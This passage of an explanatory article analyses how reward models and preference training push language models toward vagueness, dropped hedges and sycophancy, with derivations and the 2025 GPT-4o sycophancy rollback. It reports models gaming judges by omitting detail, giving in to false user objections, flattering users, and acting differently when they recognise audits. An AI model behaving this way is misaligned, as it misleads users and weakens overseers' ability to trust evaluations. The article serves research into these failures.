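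When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies learned more extreme responses. The researchers got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, compared with 4.6 for a 99% preference.

In the same paper, a model repeatedly revised its replies to red-team prompts to remove harmful content, and the researchers scored each version with reward models trained on human choices. With more revisions, harmlessness scores rose and helpfulness scores fell. The revisions changed the substance as well as the tone, often turning instructions into a warning, so the result does not isolate the effect of a caveat.

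Instructions to raters can discourage caution as well as encourage it. For this study, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful replies to evasive ones when both were harmless. Its more and less cautious models received much closer harmlessness ratings than in its earlier work, and the researchers suspected that the new instruction was the reason. Neither company gave the same replies to raters with different instructions, which would have settled whether the instructions changed the ratings.

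### What an honest hedge should earn

People want to know when a claim is doubtful, so a good reward should pay for hesitation over some claims and charge for it over others. Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is right, $g$ the points that an uncertainty marker costs when the claim is right, and $h$ the points that it gains when the claim is wrong. The average reward gap for the marker is then

$$(1-p)\,h - p\,g,$$

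and when $g$ and $h$ are both positive, the gap is positive for $p < h/(g+h)$. If $g$ is 0.2 and $h$ is 0.6, the marker pays on claims with less than a 75% chance of being right, and a policy that can judge its own reliability would learn to hedge when in doubt. Over-hedging of the pumpkin kind would follow from a reward that charged too little for needless doubt. With $g$ at 0.02, the marker would pay even on claims that were 96% likely to be right.

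Fein and colleagues start from a similar standard. A direct right answer should score highest, followed by a right answer with a marker, a wrong answer with a marker and, last, a direct wrong answer. In the notation above, neither $g$ nor $h$ should be negative. They used the same five reward models and four benchmarks as in their agreement tests and compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", leaving the answer unchanged.

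The middle four columns of the table show the percentage of wrong answers that scored higher with the marker than without it. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when the right answer has the marker and the wrong answer paired with it does not.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC (school math) | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (facts) | BigBench (mixed tasks) | Accuracy lost |
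|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 |

In 19 of the 20 combinations, the marker usually lowered the score of a wrong answer, which suggests $h$ is typically negative. If $g$ is positive and $h$ is negative, the marker lowers the score on average at every level of doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school math, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hesitant right answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

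A reward model might reasonably penalize hesitation on questions where it can identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions each reward model ranked correctly from those it got wrong. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hesitant version on 99.7% of the questions it ranked correctly and on 98.6% of the others. AllenAI-Llama-8B came much closer to penalizing hesitation only on questions it ranked correctly when tested on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%. A reward model can therefore learn roughly this rule, although AllenAI-Llama-8B followed it much less closely on the other three benchmarks.

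These tests put one stock phrase in front of short answers to questions with known solutions. They do not show how reward models would score a carefully worded caveat in a long reply about a disputed diagnosis, and the researchers did not ask people to judge the same pairs.

### Reward for stated confidence

The marker may lower the reward partly because it adds words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by changing only a number. They made two copies of each reply and added a line stating a confidence level, using a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. They scored the copies with a reward model and with a chat model that can serve as one because of its preference training. Both models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the dataset listed the original reply as the better or the worse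 of its pair. When the researchers put the high number on the worse reply and the low number on the better one, the worse reply outscored the better one far more often than it had without the numbers.

Preference data seldom contains such lines, so the reward models probably applied a broader association between assurance and approval. That association may arise because weak replies hesitate more. If models tend to write "I'm not sure" when they do not know the answer, the phrase predicts a losing reply, and a reward model can learn to penalize it even though the raters objected to the missing knowledge. The penalty would be reasonable for an unfamiliar reply but a mistake when two replies give the same answer. This might also explain why hedging could win in 2022 and lose later, since a hedge compares worse as the confident alternatives become more accurate. Nobody has tested this conjecture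 directly.

Fein and colleagues repeated the confidence test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", and checked whether each reward model favored higher stated confidence on the questions it ranked correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and close to zero for DeBERTa. Some reward models therefore favor confidence somewhat more when it is appropriate, in addition to their general bias toward it.

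Policies also sound more confident after preference training. Leng and colleagues took two chat models, each in versions from before and after preference training, and asked them to rate their confidence in their answers to multiple-choice questions. The earlier versions' ratings varied, while the later versions' ratings clustered near the top of the scale. In the researchers' own training runs, standard reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy but worsened *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The prompts in those runs did not ask for confidence ratings, so the bias toward high ratings had little chance to affect training directly. The policy may instead have learned a more assertive manner, which carried over to its ratings.

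### Vagueness escapes the charge

A reply can also reduce the risk of error by making less specific claims, without sounding unsure. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate this with two answers about exercise. One explains that regular exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The other states that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being. The vague answer expresses no uncertainty, but its claims are so broad that a rater would struggle to find a mistake.

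To compare reward models with people, the researchers used counterfactual pairs like those in their sycophancy test. They chose 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, because such questions call for specific answers. The reward models disagreed with the majority of three human judges on more than half of the pairs, so their agreement was no better than chance. The reward models chose the vague version much more often than the human judges did, and LLM judges showed the same tendency.

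Unlike in the sycophancy test, the reward models here overrated vagueness itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the raters who produced the training data penalized vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. The judges in the experiment may have been less forgiving because they saw a specific version of the same answer alongside. In ordinary preference data, two replies differ in many ways, and a rater can easily overlook a lack of substance. That would make vagueness an exploit in the strict sense, since it earns reward that people don't give it when the comparison is clear.

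The sample is small, and people may be more tolerant of broad answers to everyday questions. But the study found a similar pattern across its five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). On average, having more of a feature correlated positively with being chosen by the reward model (+0.36) and slightly negatively with being chosen by people (−0.12).

### Captions scored claim by claim

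Rewards that count errors create a more direct reason to hedge. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system for training a model to write long image captions. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, checks each against the image and records the errors on both sides. In one version, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{E_A - E_B}{2WD},$$

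limited to values between 0 and 1. Here $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted error totals of the model's caption and the reference caption, $D$ is the number of differences, and $W$ is the weight of the most serious kind of error.

Suppose the judge finds five differences, and the only error is a serious one in the model's caption, which calls an orange awning red. The reward is 0.4. If the caption had called the awning "red or orange" and the judge had let that pass, the reward would have been 0.5. Under its instructions, the judge should treat a hedge as an error whenever the image is clear, which prevents some of these gains. The researchers also added a separate penalty as a safeguard. It allows one hedging phrase per 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each phrase beyond that. Two extra hedges would cut a reward of 0.5 to 0.41, cancelling most of the gain in the example.

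The trained model produced 1.75 hedging phrases per 100 words without the penalty and 0.89 with it, just below the 1.1 allowed without penalty. The experiment shows that a small penalty could remove hedging that the original reward allowed. The paper gives no rate for the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the original reward had increased hedging. The count is also crude, since the list of phrases includes words such as "about" and "around", which often don't express doubt.

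The extra hedges did little to improve accuracy. With the penalty in place, invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per image, while missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. On a separate set of images, the model went from making 0.52 more errors than the reference captions to making 0.68 more. Some of the hedges may therefore have led the judge to count fewer mistakes without making the captions more faithful, although a difference of this size could have other causes.

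The researchers also trained models against a judge that gave each caption a single score from 0 to 10. They instructed the judge not to reward strategic hedging or length, but the models became cautious in another way, by writing less. Invented details fell sharply, but captions became much shorter and left out more facts, especially when the judge had no reference caption. In that case, the model's object-counting score on a public test dropped from 44.1 to 31.1.

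A check on the judge helps explain why omissions were rewarded. The judge found 0.80 missing facts per image when it evaluated a set of captions alongside human-written ones, but only 0.44 when it evaluated the same captions without them. The number of invented details it found also fell, but by less (36% compared with 45% for missing facts). Omissions are harder to detect without the human captions because the judge has to identify the missing fact itself rather than check a statement in the caption.

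### The decline of the disclaimer

The penalty for sounding unsure may not apply to disclaimers, which don't change the claim itself. None of these experiments measured how disclaimers affect a reward model's score. The available evidence is about how often language models produce them.

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions based on common internet searches, asking each one three times. The study counted a disclaimer only when a reply said that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice. A suggestion to see a doctor did not count. The average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

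The trend is less smooth than the averages suggest. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 average was raised by Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its replies. By 2025, the highest rate among the four models tested was 2.1%, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. Rates could also fall quickly within one product. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to interpret mammograms, the May 2024 version added a disclaimer to 11.7% of replies, the August version to 1.7% and the November version to none.

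Even the early disclaimers appeared much more often on some topics than on others. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its replies about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety, where a wrong answer can also do serious harm. Across models that interpret images, disclaimers were more common for high-risk scans than low-risk ones, and less common in models that made more accurate diagnoses.

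The researchers could not identify the cause of the decline, because developers do not publish the relevant details of training. Developers may have changed their instructions to raters, written new example answers or altered the reward, so the figures do not show that disclaimers began to lower the reward. The figures count against the idea that reward training inevitably fills replies with disclaimers, since disclaimers almost disappeared over years of further development.

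More recent models still leave out most such statements in conversations where one might expect them. For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counselors wrote 718 simulated conversations with users facing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or related crises, and edited lists of criteria for a good reply. A panel of three language models then checked replies from 25 models against these criteria. The median model met 8.3% of the criteria that required it to say that it was not a clinician or could not replace professional care. Twenty-two of the models scored between 5.4% and 10.9%, but the best reached 84.6%, so current models can meet these criteria.

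The same median model met 70.3% of the criteria about crisis resources, such as giving the number of a suicide hotline. Training has evidently treated directing the user to help differently from disclaiming expertise. Both are cautious, but only the hotline number gives the user something to act on. The low score for disclaimers may not be a clinical failing, because a language model drafted most of the lists from a fixed template that called for a disclaimer in every conversation. Clinicians then edited the drafts, but often none of them had independently thought of the disclaimer criterion.

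Rein and colleagues also tested whether models omit the behaviors on these lists because they cannot produce them. They showed 22 of the models a reply of their own that had failed a criterion beside one that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85.0% of the lost credit, the model did not prefer the reply that met the criterion, but could identify it once shown the criterion. This was partly because the alternatives were clinicians' sample replies, which the models tended to reject for reasons other than the behavior itself. When the alternative came from another model instead, the models chose it more often, but still only 34.0% of the time, up from 10.4%. These results combine all kinds of criteria, but they suggest that developers who use such models as judges in training would often withhold reward from replies that clinicians consider more complete.

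### Which rewards pay for caution

Whether a hedge pays depends on the kind of hedge and on what the reward can detect.

| Kind of caution | Source of the reward | Likely effect on the score | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty marker | Raters told to value humility | Higher | Researchers' suspicion |
| Uncertainty marker or low stated confidence | Public reward models | Lower | Direct tests, mostly on factual questions |
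| Vagueness | Public reward models | Higher than people's choices warrant | Direct test on 100 pairs |
| Hedged description | A count of false claims | Higher unless penalized | Indirect, from the effect of a penalty |
| Leaving details out | One overall score from a judge | Higher | Training runs on image captions |
| Stock reassurance | AI judgments of harmlessness | Higher | Observation without counts |
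| Disclaimer | Unknown | Unknown | Falling use, cause unidentified |

Caution tends to earn reward when it removes something a judge could mark as wrong and leaves no visible doubt. Vagueness and omission meet both conditions, but an uncertainty marker shows doubt and leaves the claim open to being marked wrong. A policy trained against a typical public reward model should therefore learn to drop "I'm not sure" and keep broad, confident statements that nobody can refute. A developer who checks for over-hedging by counting stock phrases could see the count fall while the replies become less specific.

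## How training turns a small reward advantage into a habit

Raters who pick the reply with a compliment 55% of the time have only a slight preference for compliments, but a model trained on their choices may end up complimenting almost everyone. Training moves probability toward whatever scores higher, and nothing in the objective holds the rate of compliments at 55%. How far the probability moves depends on the KL penalty.

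### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take one prompt $x$ and a fixed reward $r$. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

The number $Z(x)$ only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

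$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Putting this expression into the objective makes the reference model cancel out:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ does better than any other policy.

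Suppose that a caveat adds a constant bonus of $b$ points to any reply, and that replies with and without it otherwise score equally well. Training then multiplies the odds of a caveat by $e^{b/\beta}$. If the reference model adds a caveat to 5% of its replies, the odds start at 1 to 19. With $b/\beta = 2$, the odds grow by a factor of 7.4 and the share of replies with a caveat rises to 28%. With $b/\beta = 5$, they grow by a factor of 148 and the share reaches 89%.

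A 55% preference corresponds to a bonus of about 0.2 points, so $\beta$ is 0.1 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. At $\beta = 1$, the same preference would raise the share only from 5% to 6%. The table gives the final share for other starting points.

| Share in the reference model | b/β = 1 | b/β = 2 | b/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 60% |
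| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 7 in a million | 148 in a million |

The last row shows why a KL penalty favors habits the model already has. A feature that starts in 5% of replies, such as a stock phrase, needs a $b/\beta$ of 2.9 to reach half of all replies. A strange feature that starts in one reply in a million can also reach half, but it needs a $b/\beta$ of 13.8.

The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the model can adjust its replies to each prompt separately. Developers may stop well before the optimum, which would usually leave a weaker habit than the formula predicts. A real network also uses the same weights for every prompt, so a caveat that raises the reward on medical questions may spread to cooking questions, where it adds nothing. The constant bonus is unrealistic too, since a caveat that improves one reply can make another worse.

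### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N sampling can also make a rare feature common. If a reply with a caveat always beats one without, the winner lacks a caveat only when all N samples do. So if 5% of samples contain a caveat, $1 - 0.95^N$ of the winners will, which is 56% at N = 16 and 96% at N = 64. A bonus of any size has this effect, even a hundredth of a point, provided that nothing else affects the score.

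Other things usually affect the score too. Suppose scores vary for reasons unrelated to the caveat, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the caveat adds 0.24 points, about as much as the strongest single feature in the data Sharma and colleagues analyzed. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 samples then raises the caveat's share from 5% to about 7%, and choosing from 64 raises it to about 8%. The figures of 56% and 96% are upper limits that a small bonus would approach only if the samples were nearly equal in every other way.

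According to Shapira and colleagues, best-of-N sampling multiplies a reply's probability by exactly $N\,U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the fraction of the reference model's replies that score lower. At N = 16, a reply at the 90th percentile becomes 3.3 times as likely, and a reply at the median almost never appears. No reply can become more than N times as likely.

### When agreement grows and when it shrinks

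The reward bonus for agreeing with a user's mistake varies. Some agreeing replies are charming and others are clumsy, and their scores overlap with those of replies that correct the mistake. Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens in this case, which is more realistic than a constant bonus.

Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's replies that endorse the user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the endorsing replies and $m_0$ the average among the correcting ones. At the optimum, the share of endorsing replies changes by

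$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Sycophancy therefore grows on a prompt exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The researchers also prove a version for behaviors that come in degrees, such as how strongly a reply endorses the belief. Such a behavior increases when it covaries positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's replies, meaning that replies with more of the behavior tend to have higher $e^{r/\beta}$.

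When β is large and optimization is weak, the change in the agreement rate is roughly $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward between agreeing and non-agreeing replies, divided by β, where $p$ is the reference model's agreement rate. Even a small rater bias therefore increases agreement if it makes that gap positive. With a reward gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 1$, agreement rises by about five percentage points if the reference model endorses the mistake half the time, about one percentage point if it does so 5% of the time, and 0.02 percentage points if it does so once in a thousand replies.

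The factor $p(1-p)$ explains the difference between these cases. Training of this kind shifts probability among replies that the model already gives, so it has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model that is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is largely protected. Many models lack this protection when preference training begins. Yang and colleagues found that small open models already gave in to users after supervised fine-tuning.

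Strong optimization can reduce agreement even when agreeing replies score higher on average. As β shrinks, $e^{r/\beta}$ grows fastest for the highest-scoring replies, and a few of these can outweigh all the others. Shapira and colleagues prove this with an example in which every agreeing reply scores 1, most corrections score 0 and a few score much higher. Suppose that 5% of the corrections score 5 and that the reference model agrees half the time. Agreeing replies have the higher average, 1 against 0.25. At $\beta = 10$, agreement rises slightly, to 52%. At $\beta = 1$ it falls to 25%, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it falls below 1%, because nearly all replies are then corrections that score 5.

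A reward model might score corrections higher on average but give its highest scores to a few unusually persuasive falsehoods, like those Sharma and colleagues found by searching through 4,096 attempts. Light training would then reduce sycophancy, but heavy training would increase it. A developer who measures only the average reward gap cannot rule this out.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement by adding user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

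The agreeing replies had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The two instructions may have changed more than agreement. One told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made its replies more assured and encouraging, and reward models tend to score assured replies higher. Shapira and colleagues mention this problem but did not control for length or warmth. Also, not every prompt contained a mistake. One of their examples asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

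They next divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to replies from a different model, a version of Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning only. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and select the replies, so some connection was almost certain. The result is still informative because a gap measured on deliberately constructed replies predicted the direction of change in replies that another model wrote without such instructions.

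A version of the same Llama model that had also gone through reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the supervised version. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence because it is only one comparison and the two versions differ by a stage of training.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fits the policy directly to pairs of chosen and rejected replies. DPO relies on the expression for $r$ in the derivation above. The term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for two replies to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry comparison, leaving only terms that depend on the policy and the reference model. The reward is implicit and equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely a reply is under the policy than under the reference model.

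*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training can make a model more sycophantic even when the pairs contain no visible reward for agreement. The researchers studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers have released its training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong", and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. It switched 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after, and the rate stayed near 32% through the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program can check.

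For about half the pairs, the developers had taken the chosen reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected reply from a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, assuming that the larger model's reply was usually better. On the same test, the large model gave up 13.6% of its correct answers, compared with 0.6% for the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on these pairs alone, it gave up more than a third of its correct answers. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

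The swapped model's accuracy on the full set of questions also fell, from 56% before DPO to 39% after, partly because the test cut off its wordy answers. But the pattern held across other pairs of teachers. The researchers trained 15 models on replies from different pairs and found a correlation of 0.83 between each model's sycophancy and the logarithm of the ratio between its two teachers' rates.

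Blank and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, grade every pair to test the obvious explanation, that the chosen replies agreed with users more often. The chosen replies endorsed a user's position slightly less often, in about 5.9% of cases compared with 6.4% for the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen reply 10.6% of the time. From these figures, one would expect the dataset to make a model less sycophantic. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting the model on a fact, and the model did not give in to a false correction in any of them.

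A reward model can still favor giving in when its training data contains no example of it. If one model wrote every chosen reply and another wrote every rejected reply, the score that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability of writing a given text to the second's. That score also applies to situations the data never covers. If the two models were Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, giving in would be worth about ln(22.5), or 3.1 points, because Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often. Blank and colleagues use this approximation to motivate their analysis. It shows how the transfer could happen, but they do not establish that the network learns it this way.

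Trying to remove the responsible examples did not work either. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in the model's internal activations between the two replies matched the change DPO had caused. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs ranked this way had reduced a different unwanted behavior by 63%. Here, dropping 60,000 had little effect, yet training on 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the large-and-small-model half was enough to reproduce the sycophancy of the released DPO model, so the signal seems to be spread thinly through the data.

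Training the model only to copy the chosen replies raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO, which learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected replies. Six other methods that use this contrast raised it at least as much as DPO did. Using many teacher models also limited the increase. The other main part of the OLMo data, which draws on 23 models and has GPT-4.1 pick the winners, raised the rate to only 21%.

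The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a particular wrong answer, such as "No, the answer is B." The model gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, but the rate could hardly rise from where it started. Several of the objections that don't name an answer contain an order, such as "Correct yourself immediately." Training the model to resemble a more capable assistant may have made it more obedient in general, not specifically more inclined to agree. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the model couldn't say why it disagreed because it had to reply with a single letter.

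The theorems still apply to whatever reward the training implies. With this route, however, the gap can be invisible in the preference data. A developer could check every pair for flattery and false agreement, find that the raters or judges favored correction, and still produce a more sycophantic model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known release of a sycophantic model began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished the rollout the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

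Users had noticed at once. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and said the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a more dangerous exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

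OpenAI gave two explanations within about a week. In one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, so the model leaned toward replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its longer account, from May 2, OpenAI explains that it trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

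The odds formula shows how such a change could have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores flattery at −0.3 points and the signal from users scores it at +0.4. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, flattery loses 0.16 points overall. If the scores stay the same but the two signals have equal weight, it gains 0.05 points. With $\beta = 0.05$ and flattery in 20% of the reference model's replies, this change in weights raises the optimal share of flattering replies from about 1% to about 40%.

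OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It has not published the weights, so nobody outside the company can check how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI also found that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In later tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, including a profile of the user in the prompt had a related effect.

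The company's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Much of this data reflects the same kind of approval that the new reward signal measured, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally pass.

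The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI trusted the positive numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

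### Where released models stand

Blank and colleagues also tested ten released open models, measuring the percentage of correct answers that each model gave up after a user objected.

| Model | User names no alternative | User names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.7% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.2% | 97.2% |
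| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 75.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.4% | 97.7% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 27.1% | 53.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 33.0% | 94.5% |

These are small or medium-sized models, well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the forced one-letter answers may exaggerate how readily they would change a correct answer under pressure in an ordinary chat. But all ten models had just answered these easy questions correctly, and naming a wrong answer made every model change its answer on about half of them or more. The ranking also changes with the wording. Qwen3-0.6B almost never changes its answer in the first column but does so more often than OLMo-2-32B in the second.

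More recent commercial models also differ widely, at least in the rates of excessive praise that Vennemeyer and colleagues measured. Praise and false agreement can vary separately, so those rates do not predict how often the models accept a user's mistake.

Anthropic's own measurements suggest that its models have become less sycophantic. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a summary of the company's figures, reports that the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on measures of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions. They also did better than every other leading model in a November 2025 comparison using Petri, Anthropic's publicly available tool for automated audits. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" again between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

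The same assessment found that Sonnet 5 gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The report does not establish that one change caused the other, but a trade-off would be unsurprising. A penalty that makes unearned encouragement less likely will also reduce deserved encouragement, unless the reward differs between the two.

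Later system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, give less direct evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports results broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5 on a group of tests that includes user wellbeing. Wellbeing tests partly cover sycophancy, but a model that handles a mental health crisis well can still overpraise a business plan.

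Audits may also make models look better than they are, because recent models often recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. These percentages cover audits of many behaviors, not only sycophancy, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A low sycophancy score from an audit is therefore better evidence when tests on ordinary conversations, where the model has less reason to suspect an evaluation, give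 a similar result.

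## The case that these are ordinary replies made universal

In the odds formula, a caveat or compliment spreads because it receives a bonus. A phrase can also spread without a bonus for its content if raters simply prefer text that sounds familiar. Reward training would then make already common replies nearly universal.

### How a taste for the familiar sharpens a distribution

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put this idea in mathematical form. They start from psychological research suggesting that people like what they have met before, find easily processed statements more convincing, and question information less when it fits what they already believe. Raters should therefore lean toward conventional text even when a less conventional reply is just as good. To measure how conventional a reply is, the researchers use its log-probability under a base model. They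 write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the reply, $\alpha$ is the strength of the typicality bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that affects every reply to a prompt equally.

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$. Putting the biased reward into this expression adds a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. The noise drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, which leaves

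$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 widens the gaps between them. If a model has four equally useful ways to open a reply, usefulness cancels out and only the power changes their relative probabilities.

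| Opening | Reference model | γ = 3 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 5% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 0.1% |
| D | 10% | 1% | under 0.001% |

A $\gamma$ of 3 means $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. Opening A was no better than the others, but it now begins almost two-thirds of replies, and opening D has nearly disappeared.

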